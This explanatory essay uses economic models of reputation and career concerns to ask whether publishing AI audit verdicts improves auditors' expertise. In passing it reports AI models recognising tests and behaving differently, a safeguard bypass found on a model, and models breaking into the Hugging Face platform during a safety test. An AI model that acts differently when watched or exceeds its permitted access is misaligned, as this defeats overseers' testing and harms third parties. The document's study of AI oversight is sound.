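# Does publishing AI audit results make auditors more expert?

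## What AI auditors do and how they earn a reputation

In an AI audit, a body outside the developer examines an AI system or the developer's practices and gives a verdict, for example that the system meets a stated requirement or has a serious flaw. The audited company is usually the firm that built the system, but it can also be a firm that only uses it. Outsiders rarely see inside these systems, so buyers, regulators and the public rely on what auditors tell them and on how good they believe the auditors to be.

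The word "audit" is used in different ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for work that draws on deep access to a company's non-public information, and uses "assessment" as the looser term. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "third party assessments" for evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's safety. The wider sense of "audit" covers all of this work, including outside model evaluations, in which a team gives a system questions or tasks and analyses the responses. The wider sense is more useful for a question about reputation, because an evaluator who publishes a finding puts its reputation at risk whatever the exercise is called.

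A contract normally fixes the scope of the audit and what the auditor may see. The auditor then gathers evidence, analyses it and writes a report, ideally after giving the company a chance to correct factual errors. In the lightest kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, a small team spends a few weeks querying a model from outside. The team might report finding no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that such an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that one that runs for months and checks the company's documents against direct evidence costs $1 million or more.

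### Who performs audits and who reads them

Many of the best-known auditors are small research organisations, often non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what the newest models can do and what risks follow. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model is secretly working against its developers' intentions. Consulting and accounting firms have begun entering the field. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and pay for their work. Certification firms such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products, use an older arrangement in which a manufacturer pays for a mark that shoppers trust.

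Governments also test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute examines the most powerful ones before release, with an annual budget of about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute cannot compel companies to hand over a model and depends on their goodwill.

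In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, head of the policy non-profit Fathom, estimated that the evaluation field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff but raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri attribute 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year to the wider British assurance sector, but that sector includes think tanks as well as testers.

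An audited company's executives and board may see the full audit report, and a regulator sometimes does, but everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. Investors, insurers and firms that build products on a model want to know whether they can rely on it, but very few of them could tell a well-designed test from a poor one. Other auditors could, and so could the audited company's own researchers, who have a stake in the result.

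### What expertise means

Expertise is the technical skill that makes an auditor's verdicts more accurate and that takes time and money to acquire. Part of this skill is designing tests. A test has to measure the ability it claims to measure, under conditions close to real use. Even a good test stops being useful once every model scores near the top, because the scores no longer separate a dangerous model from a harmless one. Replacing it can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, built on software vulnerabilities that nobody has published. Such a vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to outbid the Russian and North Korean governments for it.

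Another part of an auditor's work is elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. A model that fails a task when asked plainly may succeed with better instructions or extra software tools. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* describes METR's researchers as trying to determine whether a system could do something dangerous "if you asked just right". Weak elicitation is hard to spot from outside, because a skilled team and an unskilled one can both truthfully report that they found nothing. Models now make the job harder by recognising that they are being tested and changing how they behave.

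Some auditors examine a model's internals, meaning the numerical weights produced by training and the patterns of activity that run through them, to find what its outward behaviour does not reveal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, a research company, will do this on OpenAI's training runs. Most evaluators can't, because they can only query the model through the same kind of interface that customers use.

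Judging a company's safeguards takes a different skill, closer to investigation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a November 2026 agreement under which staff of Transluce, a research non-profit, will spend six weeks inside OpenAI assessing how well the company's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Work like this depends on talking to people as well as on code. Company employees "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Policy guidelines summarised in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) extend the assessment to privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias, physical safety and the incentives inside the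 company. Few organisations cover all of these areas, so Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialists as subcontractors.

So far, auditors cannot buy these skills as software. After OpenAI's models broke into the software platform Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, but in their report they rated those agents significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

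### The verdict, the evidence and the later check

"Publishing an audit" can mean releasing the verdict, the methods and evidence behind it, or a later check on whether the verdict was right. Each may well affect an auditor's motives differently.

Readers who see only an auditor's verdict can compare it with other auditors' verdicts or with what they already believed, but they can do little else with it.

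Methods and evidence include the test design, the results, the time and access the auditor had, and the reasoning that connects them to the verdict. Specialists can judge these without waiting for something to go wrong. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work, which would encourage more thorough review. But full disclosure has risks. A developer could train its next model on published test questions, which would spoil the test, and an answer key for a biological weapons test is itself dangerous. Agreements between companies and auditors can therefore set different rules for the verdict and the evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes one under which OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact evidence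 but not to suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

A later check is evidence from after an audit that shows whether its verdict was right, such as an incident, a repeat audit or a replication. The auditor usually has no control over it. Somebody has to produce the evidence, and somebody has to connect it to the original verdict. That connection is impossible if the verdict never became public.

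### Why an audit is hard to judge even after the client has paid

Economists use the term credence good for a service whose quality the buyer cannot assess even after buying it. Car repair is the standard example, because the driver leaves with a working car and never learns whether it needed the new part. AI audits have the same problem. If an auditor declares a system safe and nothing bad happens, the client cannot tell whether the system is safe or nobody has tried to misuse it yet. If the auditor instead reports a flaw and the company fixes it before release, the harm that would have confirmed the warning never occurs.

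The audited system also changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Britain's institute found a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards and OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. The public would therefore have learned little about the quality of the earlier testing from an incident involving that version.

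Careful wording makes an auditor's work even harder to check. Alex Mallen of the safety non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. An honest auditor therefore limits the verdict to those settings. "We found no evidence in three weeks" stays true even if the system later does what the auditor looked for, and a reader cannot easily tell whether a better team would have found it.

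Even when an auditor's work is checked, the check may come late. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, cites the credit rating agencies, which gave bundles of bad loans their highest grade before the 2008 financial crash. The penalties took roughly a decade to arrive and never threatened the agencies' survival, while refusing to give those grades would have lost them market share immediately.

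### How one verdict moves a reputation

An auditor's reputation is what clients, regulators and the public believe about its ability, given what they have seen. An example with invented numbers shows how a later check changes that belief. Suppose half of all auditors are skilled and give the right verdict 90% of the time, while the rest are right 60% of the time. A client who knows nothing else about an auditor starts by putting the chance that it is skilled at 50%.

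If a later check tests one verdict from each of 100 such auditors, 45 of the 50 skilled auditors turn out to be right, as do 30 of the 50 others. Skilled auditors therefore gave 45 of the 75 correct verdicts, so a client who learns that an auditor's verdict was right should raise the probability that the auditor is skilled from 0.5 to 0.6. Skilled auditors gave 5 of the 25 wrong verdicts, so a wrong verdict should lower that probability to 0.2.

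Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. In words: take the belief before the evidence, multiply it by the probability of that evidence if the auditor is skilled, and divide by the probability of that evidence across all auditors. In symbols, with S for a skilled auditor, U for a less skilled one, R for a verdict proved right and W for a verdict proved wrong:

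P(S | R) = P(R | S) × P(S) / (P(R | S) × P(S) + P(R | U) × P(U))

P(S | R) = 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

P(S | W) = 0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2

An error lowers an auditor's reputation three times as much as a correct verdict raises it. Correct verdicts are weak evidence of skill because both skilled and unskilled auditors often reach them, whereas skilled auditors rarely make errors. With these numbers, an auditor who makes one error needs four correct verdicts in a row to bring their reputation back above 0.5.

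The same arithmetic gives the size of the incentive to become skilled. After one checked verdict, a skilled auditor's expected reputation is 0.56 (a nine-in-ten chance of 0.6 and a one-in-ten chance of 0.2), and a less skilled auditor's is 0.44. Skill therefore adds 0.12 to expected reputation per checked verdict. If only one verdict in ten is ever checked, and clients learn nothing from the other nine, the advantage shrinks to 0.012 per audit. An auditor deciding whether to spend a year learning to read model internals has to weigh that advantage, and the income it brings, against the cost of the year.

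Poor working conditions also make verdicts less informative about an auditor's skill. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. If haste cut skilled auditors' accuracy from 90% to 70% and left the others at 60%, a correct verdict would raise clients' belief that an auditor is skilled only to 0.54, and a wrong one would lower it only to 0.43.

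### Two effects that publication could have

Economists use the term "career concerns" for the motive to appear able because future work and pay depend on it. Publishing audit results increases the number of people whose opinion matters to an auditor, which could strengthen the auditor's reason to acquire expertise. With more readers, someone is more likely to repeat the test, or to remember the verdict when an incident occurs. Errors then come to light, clients move to auditors who make fewer of them, and those auditors recover the cost of learning.

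Publishing audit results could also make auditors less expert. Suppose an auditor's tests hint at a flaw in a system that every other tester has passed. If no later evidence shows whether the flaw is real, readers may well take the lone warning for a mistake. The auditor can protect its reputation by agreeing with the others. This is conformism, which means giving the verdict people expect from an able auditor, against one's own evidence. Familiar tests are safer than new ones for the same reason. An auditor who plays safe in this way has little use for deeper skill, because guessing the expected verdict takes little skill.

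Commercial dependence has a similar effect. Jefferson Public Radio reports that evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." They fear losing access to the company's models, and that fear would exist even if every report stayed private, because the company would still read it. But an unfavourable finding does the company more damage once it is public, so publication may make the auditor more cautious about writing it down.

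## Models in which a published verdict makes auditors conform

An auditor who wants to be accurate, has an honest client and doesn't fear losing access can still do better by hiding what the tests found. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) worked out when this is true of experts in general. Prat distinguishes seeing what an expert did, which for an audit is the verdict, from seeing how it turned out, which is the later check. In the model, more later checks always help, but a visible verdict can do harm.

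### How Prat's model works

The model has an expert and someone who relies on the expert, whom economists call the principal. Here the expert is an auditor, and the principal is a regulator or client who will decide whether to use that auditor again. Events run in this order:

1. Chance settles whether the auditor is able or weak and whether the system is flawed or sound. Nobody knows either fact, and the auditor does not know its own ability.
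2. The auditor runs tests and gets a private signal that points to a flaw or to a sound system. An able auditor's signal is more accurate.
3. The auditor announces a verdict, which need not match the signal.
4. The verdict turns out right or wrong.
5. The principal revises the belief that the auditor is able. That belief is the auditor's entire payoff, and it stands for future work.

Prat also assumes that an auditor who follows the signal will be right more often than one who ignores it and always guesses the more common kind of system. The principal wants a correct verdict now, which Prat calls discipline, and wants to learn which auditors are able, which Prat calls sorting.

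If the principal could see the auditor's private signal directly, one of the two possible signals would normally be better news about the auditor's ability than the other. For example, if weak auditors usually miss flaws, an auditor who has seen one is probably able. Prat calls the signal that is better news the "smart realization". It need not be the signal that is more often correct.

### A worked example

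Prat's numerical example can be restated in terms of audits. Half of all auditors are able, and half of all systems have a serious flaw. An able auditor always recognises a flaw, but its tests of a sound system are right only half the time. A weak auditor's tests are right half the time on any system. Suppose there are 400 audits, 100 for each combination of auditor type and system type, and that, for now, every auditor announces exactly what its tests showed.

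| Verdict | The system turns out to be | Able auditors | Weak auditors | Chance that the auditor is able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | flawed | 100 | 50 | 2/3 |
| Flaw | sound | 50 | 50 | 1/2 |
| Pass | flawed | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Pass | sound | 50 | 50 | 1/2 |

Here, auditors who saw a flaw are more likely to be able, because 150 of the 250 who saw one are able, compared with 50 of the 150 who saw none.

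An auditor whose tests found nothing should think the system is probably sound, because that is true in 100 of those 150 cases. If the auditor honestly passes the system, its expected reputation is 1/3 (a one-third chance of 0 and a two-thirds chance of 1/2). If it announces a flaw instead, its expected reputation is 5/9. So auditors who find nothing announce a flaw anyway, and every system gets a flaw verdict. Readers learn nothing from the verdicts. Half of the verdicts are right, and each auditor's reputation stays at 1/2.

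Prat points out a second, equally uninformative outcome of this kind, in which every auditor passes every system. It is stable as long as readers would think no better of an auditor who reported a flaw.

Suppose instead that the principal learns only whether each verdict was right. Honest auditors are right in 250 of the 400 audits, and able auditors account for 150 of those, so a right verdict gives a reputation of 3/5. A wrong verdict gives 1/3. (Prat prints 2/5 for the last figure, but the example's numbers give 1/3, and the argument is the same with either.) The auditor can now look able only by being right as often as possible, so it follows its evidence. Accuracy rises from 1/2 to 5/8, and the principal also learns something about who is able.

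If the example is reversed, auditors pass everything. Able auditors now always recognise a sound system but are right only half the time about a flawed one, while weak auditors are still right half the time about both. A pass becomes the smart signal, and the table holds with "flaw" and "pass" exchanged. An auditor who has found a real flaw does better by passing the system anyway.

Both versions have counterparts in AI audits. When auditors try to elicit dangerous abilities from a model, a weak team misses an ability that a strong team would find, so reporting one makes a team look more expert. When automated tools flag hundreds of suspicious results, the skill may lie in recognising which are harmless, and auditors then look more expert if they report little cause for alarm.

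### Skill that shows in only one verdict

Prat gives an exact condition for honest reporting to survive in public. Let D be the extra share of flawed systems that able auditors recognise, compared with weak ones, and let A be the extra share of sound systems that able auditors recognise. Let F₁ be the share of flawed systems on which an average auditor sees a flaw, F₀ the share of sound systems on which it wrongly sees one, and p the chance that a system is flawed. If a flaw is the smart signal, auditors report honestly when

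A / D ≥ (p / (1 − p)) × (F₀ / F₁)

The left side compares what skill adds on sound systems with what it adds on flawed ones. In the example, A is 0, so the left side is 0. The right side is 2/3, so honest reporting isn't possible. Honest reporting becomes possible when Prat changes only the share of sound systems in which able auditors wrongly see a flaw, from half to a quarter or less, because an auditor who bluffs by reporting a flaw in a sound system then looks weak.

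The condition also shows that publication is harmless when skill helps equally on sound and flawed systems and the evidence is worth following. The harm in Prat's model comes from skill that helps more on one kind of system than on the other. In the invented figures used earlier to illustrate Bayes' rule, able auditors are right 90% of the time and the rest 60%, whatever the system, so A / D is 1. The right side of the condition is 1/3 when half of all systems are flawed. Auditors therefore report honestly, and the principal gains from seeing their verdicts because a verdict together with its outcome always carries at least as much information as the outcome alone.

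Lopsided skill also makes a verdict most revealing about an auditor, so the principal has every reason to look at it once the audit is over. Honest reporting therefore depends on the principal credibly promising beforehand not to look.

### Verdicts and later checks together

The models so far assume that every verdict is later checked against the outcome, which rarely happens with AI audits. Prat instead lets the verdict and its outcome each become visible only with some probability. For any given chance of a later check, auditors stay honest only if the chance of the verdict being visible is no higher than some limit, and that limit never falls as later checks become more common. Prat writes that "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure". An auditor who bluffs is wrong more often than one who really saw a flaw, but only a later check can reveal this.

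Prat does not put numbers on this, but they can be calculated from the condition in the proof. In the original example, if c is the chance that a verdict is later checked, auditors stay honest only if the principal sees the verdict no more than 2c / (6 + c) of the time. That limit is 29% when every verdict is later checked and 3% when one in ten is.

Suppose instead that able auditors still catch every flaw but wrongly see one in only 10% of sound systems. Auditors then stay honest even if every verdict is public, as long as at least two in nine verdicts are later checked. Below that rate, an auditor who found nothing does better by reporting a flaw. The same publication rule can therefore improve verdicts in a field that checks them often, but lead auditors to misreport in one that seldom does.

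Prat concludes that a decision should not become public before people can begin to judge its consequences. He notes that even Sweden, which has an old and strong freedom of information law, releases the working papers behind a government decision only after carrying out the decision. An auditor could likewise withhold a verdict until an incident, a repeat audit or a set date. But people deciding whether to use a new model need the verdict before then.

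### Can an audit hide its verdict?

Prat mainly has fund managers in mind. An investor can enjoy good returns without seeing which shares the manager bought, so hiding the portfolio does the investor little harm. Prat cites a 1992 comparison in which American pension funds, whose managers explain their strategies to professional clients, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly see returns. This fits the model, but it is weak support because the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

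Unlike a portfolio, an audit verdict is useful only if someone reads it. "Concealing" verdicts can therefore only mean that a regulator reads each one and acts on it, while the public sees a record of how often the auditor was right. But the regulator and the audited company still form opinions of the auditor. If either influences who gets the next contract, as the company often does, the auditor has the same reason to bluff even though fewer people see the verdict.

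An accuracy record can also reveal the verdict. Prat (2004), in a longer draft of *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, notes that with only two possible investments, an investor who knew the return and the share prices could deduce the portfolio. Similarly, when an audit has two possible verdicts, if a system fails and the public learns that its auditor was wrong, everyone knows that the auditor passed it. To hide individual verdicts, the record would have to pool many audits, and few AI auditors have many verdicts that have been checked.

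The model also assumes that the truth comes out whichever verdict the auditor gives. In AI audits it often doesn't, because a company that hears of a flaw may fix it. Wrongly passing a system leads to incidents, while false alarms mostly go unexposed, so an auditor who bluffs by reporting a flaw takes less risk than in the model.

Even a complete record could mislead if it treats all mistakes alike. In *Costly transparency*, Fox and Van Weelden show that a principal can be worse off for seeing the consequences of an agent's decisions when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 40% chance that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Passing the model is the verdict most likely to be right, so an auditor graded on its share of right answers would pass it, even though almost any regulator would want the warning.

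In Prat's model an auditor can announce any verdict without evidence, but a real auditor who reports a flaw can often demonstrate it, for instance with a set of instructions that makes the AI misbehave every time. Publishing that evidence stops auditors from inventing flaws of this kind. Nobody can demonstrate in the same way that a flaw is absent, so an auditor who doesn't want to seem alarmist can still report having found nothing. Where auditors publish their evidence, conformism is therefore more likely to produce undeserved passes than invented flaws. Auditors can still bluff in either direction when a verdict rests on judgement, such as whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

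### Verdicts that readers already expect

In Prat's model, auditors conform because one verdict makes them look cleverer than the other. Auditors can also conform because readers already have a firm opinion of the system. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analyse this second case in *Reputational cheap talk*, and it is closer to the worry about a lone warning over a system that every other tester has passed. As in Prat's model, the expert has a private signal and does not know its own ability. The audience judges the expert by comparing its report with the truth.

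In the simplest case, the signal has two values and skill helps equally on both. Honest reporting is then possible only if the prior probability that readers give to the likelier answer is no higher than the average accuracy of auditors. If half the auditors are right 90% of the time and half are right 60% of the time, average accuracy is 75%, so readers must give the likelier answer a probability of at most 75%.

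Suppose readers are 80% sure that a model is sound, and an auditor's tests point to a flaw. The test results should raise the auditor's estimate of the chance of a flaw from 20% to 43%, which a regulator would want to know. But the auditor still thinks the model is more likely sound, so passing it is safest for the auditor's reputation. Auditors therefore pass the model whatever their tests show, and readers learn nothing from a pass.

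Hiding the verdict does not help when the evidence is too weak to overturn the prior belief. A pass is then more likely to be right, so even an auditor judged only on accuracy would pass the AI model. Prat's model excludes this case by assuming that the evidence is strong enough.

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when experts' signals are finely graded, full honesty is almost never stable, so auditors would probably still not be fully honest if they could report a degree of concern instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose readers took every report at face value. Some combinations of report and outcome would make the expert look more able than other combinations would. The expert would therefore choose the report with the best expected effect on their reputation, which usually differs from what they saw. Readers would work this out and stop taking reports at face value.

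In Ottaviani and Sørensen's main examples, experts shade their reports towards what the audience expects, because an extreme report makes their information look unreliable. Suppose the public expects a risk score of 50, an auditor's tests give 80, and the auditor's best estimate after weighing both is 65. If readers expect to hear the raw test result, the auditor gains by claiming it was 65. Readers who know this are not fooled on average, but they cannot recover the missing detail. In an earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (1999), Ottaviani and Sørensen found that an expert can at best credibly convey whether the risk is higher or lower than expected, but not by how much. Readers also learn slowly about the expert's ability.

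Ottaviani and Sørensen found two special cases in which experts still report honestly. In the first, the audience has no prior expectation, which is hard to imagine for a well-known AI system. In the second, which has more practical use, the expert sees either the exact truth or noise, and nobody could guess the exact truth by luck. The honest report is then the only one with any chance of being right. The second case comes close to describing an auditor who claims that one specific sequence of requests will get past a model's safeguards, but not one who calls the safeguards "moderately robust".

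Adding competitors does not necessarily reduce conformity. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that when several experts report at the same time, with independent evidence, each behaves as it would alone, even if each wants to be thought better than the others. This result fails if the experts' errors are correlated, which seems likely when AI auditors use the same public tests. It also fails if the expert with the highest reputation gets all the work.

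### Auditors who know how good they are

Both models assume auditors are as uncertain about their own ability as everyone else. If auditors know their own ability, the pressure to conform weakens, though Prat says the main results still hold. Ottaviani and Sørensen work out the most informative stable outcome for the two-signal case.

In the earlier example, readers are 80% sure that the AI model is sound. If auditors know whether their own accuracy is 90% or 60%, an able auditor who sees signs of a flaw should put its probability at 69%, and so warns with confidence. A weak auditor who sees the same signs should put it at only 27%. In the stable outcome, able auditors always report what they see, while weak auditors who see signs of a flaw report them a little over half the time and otherwise suppress them.

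When auditors know their own ability, dissent carries some prestige, so weak auditors give warnings that they think are probably false. Every auditor also has a reason to exaggerate when the audience expects an overall opinion instead of a raw test result, because able experts tend to hold stronger opinions. Self-knowledge can therefore make auditors less cautious but somewhat too alarmist.

Whether to assume that AI auditors know their own ability depends partly on their experience. An auditor learns how good it is largely from later checks of its verdicts. In a young field with few such checks, many teams cannot know how good they are, and these teams are under the most pressure to agree with everyone else.

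### Audits by a group

The models so far concern one auditor with one verdict, but in large audits a team reaches a joint conclusion. Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, studies committees whose members care about their reputations. When outsiders see only the group's decision, members tend to vote for the outcome the voting rule already favours. For example, if a reform needs more than a simple majority, members vote against it more often, which makes reforms even harder to pass. Publishing individual votes removes this effect. But Levy also finds that a secret vote with the right voting rule can produce better decisions than an open vote.

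If Levy's result carries over, anonymous votes would give members of an audit team that needs near-unanimity to declare a serious flaw a further reason not to vote for declaring one. The answer may also depend on who is on the team. Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2023), in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, find that open voting restrains the biases of competent members, while secret voting restrains those of incompetent members. Open voting leads to better decisions when biases are large, and secret voting does otherwise.

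### Publishing the number of conflicts of interest

Bias in an audit often has a known source, such as a contract with the audited company. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) shows that publishing only the number of conflicts of interest can give experts a stronger reason to report honestly than publishing each auditor's conflicts by name.

In their model, each member of a panel has a tie that favours one verdict. Each tie is equally likely to favour either verdict, independently of the others. Members see evidence privately, do not know their own ability, and are privately worse off if they report against their tie. They file sealed verdicts under their own names at the same time, and the truth eventually becomes known. An official who has verified the ties commits beforehand to one of three policies: publish nothing about them, publish each member's tie by name, or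 publish only how many members lean each way. The official publishes any information about ties only after the verdicts are locked.

Lukyanov and Salakhov then ask how much reputation a member gains by following evidence against its own tie when almost everyone follows their ties. In a very large panel, the gain is four times as large under secrecy as under naming, and five times as large under the count.

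Naming who gave each verdict does worst because members with ties to the company have an excuse for a mistaken pass. Readers expect a pass from them whether or not they are able, so they hardly hold the mistake against them. Secrecy removes this excuse. Publishing the count of verdicts does better still, because readers know how many members should have leaned each way and can compare that number with the count. A rare verdict against a member's ties then changes what readers infer about everyone on the panel.

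The ratio holds only for large panels. By the paper's formula, the count scores about 2.3 on the same scale for a panel of three, which is better than naming but well below the 4 for secrecy. The count exceeds secrecy only on panels of ten or more, and reaches about 4.8 at fifty members.

If members behave the same way under either policy, readers learn as much from the count as from the names. Suppose fourteen members of a panel of twenty have ties that favour a pass, but only twelve vote to pass. That is fewer than the ties alone would predict, which is evidence that the system is flawed. Knowing which members had which ties would not improve the estimate of whether it is.

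Lukyanov and Salakhov also consider a panel whose verdicts are never checked later, a case of particular interest for AI audits. Under secrecy and naming, the gain from being among the first to defy a tie disappears. Under the count it survives, and in large panels it approaches three-quarters of the gain under secrecy when the truth is later revealed. They prove this only for the first few members who defy a tie, so it does not establish that a whole panel would report honestly.

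Even where publishing the count makes honest reporting possible, everyone following their ties remains a possible outcome. The proof that only the count can make honest reporting possible covers panels whose average member is right less than about 72% of the time. The scheme also needs ties that outsiders cannot work out, but many AI auditors' funders and clients are public knowledge. Most importantly, the ties must point in different directions. If the audited company pays every auditor on the panel, the count equals the size of the panel, so publishing it reveals every auditor's tie.

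## Models of when publication makes auditors learn more or less

Auditors in Prat's model choose only what to report, but real auditors also choose how much to learn. One might spend a year studying the internals of AI models while another keeps rerunning public tests, and publication affects what each gets in return.

### Effort as a way to look able

*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom 1999) sets out the standard model of career concerns. A manager's output in each period is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see the output but not its parts, and nobody, including the manager, knows how talented the manager is. Employers pay in advance what they expect the manager to produce, so working harder today cannot raise today's wage. But it raises today's output, and employers will attribute part of a good result to talent and offer a higher wage next time.

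Employers work out how hard a manager in that position will work and allow for it, so on average they are not fooled. The manager still has to work hard, because slacking would make them look less talented than they are. Holmstrom compares this to a rat race.

The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) solves a two-period version in which effort costs the manager half its square:

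effort = V / (V + N)

V is employers' uncertainty about talent and N is the luck in each result, both measured as variances. If V and N are both 1, effort is 1/2. If N rises to 4, effort falls to 1/5. An auditor's result is a verdict that a later check proves right or wrong, and an unreliable check adds to N.

The manager's motive to work hard to prove their talent fades as employers learn how good they are. If V and N both start at 1, the first result makes up half of the employers' new estimate of talent, the second a third and the tenth an eleventh. Once employers know the manager's talent, working harder no longer changes their estimate.

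In Holmstrom's model, the motive to make an effort lasts because talent drifts, so employers never finish learning about it. Effort settles at a steady level, which is higher if talent drifts more or if employers see results more accurately. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors without qualitatively changing the conclusions. Skill at testing AI probably drifts fast. An auditor who could draw out everything last year's models could do may struggle with models that recognise a test, so its old record soon becomes a weaker guide to its current skill.

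The motive also depends on short contracts. In Holmstrom's model, employers bid for the manager anew each period. Julien Prat and Jovanovic (2014) found that uncertainty about ability harms incentives when both sides can commit fully to a long relationship. An employer who writes a long contract wants effort rather than the talent a market pays for. A regulator that hired one auditor for ten years would therefore have to write the reward for good work into the contract.

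### What a later check is worth

The invented auditors used earlier to explain Bayes' rule give an idea of the size of the motive. A later check moves an auditor's reputation from 0.5 to 0.6 if the verdict was right and to 0.2 if it was wrong. Suppose training would make an auditor right five more times in every hundred. Suppose also that readers don't know about the training, so they react to each verdict as before. Then

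worth of training = chance of a later check × gain in accuracy × (reputation if right − reputation if wrong)

If someone checks every verdict, the training is worth 1 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 of reputation per audit. If someone checks only 30% of verdicts, it is worth 0.006. Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor with a reputation of 1 will earn $10 million more in the future than one with a reputation of 0. Training that costs $150,000 then pays for itself after one audit if someone checks every verdict, but takes about three audits if someone checks only 30%.

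Skill lasts, so an auditor gains from it on many audits, but the gain from each audit shrinks as readers become surer how skilled the auditor is. Suppose readers already believe an auditor is skilled with probability 0.95. A right verdict raises that to 0.97 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.83. The difference in reputation between a right and a wrong verdict is now 0.14 instead of 0.40, and the same training is worth 0.007. For an auditor with a reputation of 0.05, the difference is 0.06 and the training is worth 0.003. So if a published record gives one auditor a very good reputation and another a very bad one, both have less reason to learn, unless readers think their skill may have changed since.

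### How much of the record to publish

Publishing more of an auditor's record does not always draw out more effort, although more accurate results do in Holmstrom's model. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) gives a simple example. A student has a talent of 0, 1 or 5, each equally likely, and studying adds one point to the exam grade. The student's reward is the job market's estimate of their talent, minus the burden of studying, which is between 1/3 and 2/3 in the same units.

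If the school publishes exact grades, studying helps only a student with a talent of 0, who can then be mistaken for a 1. A student has a one in three chance of having that talent, so studying raises the expected reward by at most 1/3, which isn't enough to make students study. Now suppose the school publishes only whether a student passed by getting a grade of at least 1. If the market expects no one to study, it values a pass at 3, the average of 1 and 5. Studying guarantees a pass, so it raises the expected reward from 2 to 3. If the market expects everyone to study, it expects everyone to pass and values a pass at 2. A student who doesn't study then has a one in three chance of failing, and so loses 2/3 on average. Studying is worth the effort in both cases.

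The cruder record draws out more effort because it lets a mediocre student earn the same grade as a brilliant one. A regulator could similarly have someone else repeat some of an auditor's measurements, known as a back-check, and publish only whether the auditor met an accuracy threshold. This might push weak teams harder than publishing exact error rates. But the example assumes an odd spread of talent, with two types close together and one far ahead. Dewatripont and colleagues also prove that exact grades draw out more effort than pass or fail when talent and luck follow regular distributions such as the bell curve.

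Their results are more useful for deciding what to publish alongside the verdicts. Information about luck strengthens auditors' motive to work, while information about fixed talent weakens it. In Holmstrom's formula, if V and N are both 1, effort is 1/2. Publishing how much time and access an auditor had helps readers tell bad conditions from bad work. If that removes half of N, effort rises to 2/3, which supports the practice of evaluators who state how many days they had with a model. Publishing where the auditor's staff studied tells readers about talent in advance. If that removes half of V, effort falls to 1/3, because readers then rely less on verdicts to judge talent. Unlike a list of old degrees, credentials that an auditor can earn only by learning strengthen the motive to work, because they depend on effort.

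These comparisons treat readers' expectations of the auditor as fixed. Rodina (2017), in *Information Design and Career Concerns*, lets them adjust and finds that full publication then brings out the most effort only if effort also makes results more revealing of ability. Effort does this on a difficult task, where anyone who shirks will fail and only able people who work are likely to succeed, but not on a mundane task, where anyone who works will succeed and ability affects the result only for those who shirk.

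The invented auditors do a difficult task. If all of them train, the skilled ones are right 95% of the time and the rest 65%, and the difference in reputation between being right and being wrong grows from 0.40 to 0.47. An auditor who skips the training then loses 0.023 per checked verdict, whereas training gains an auditor only 0.02 when readers don't expect it. Training that costs 0.022 is therefore worthwhile only if readers expect it, so a field could settle into either everyone training or no one training.

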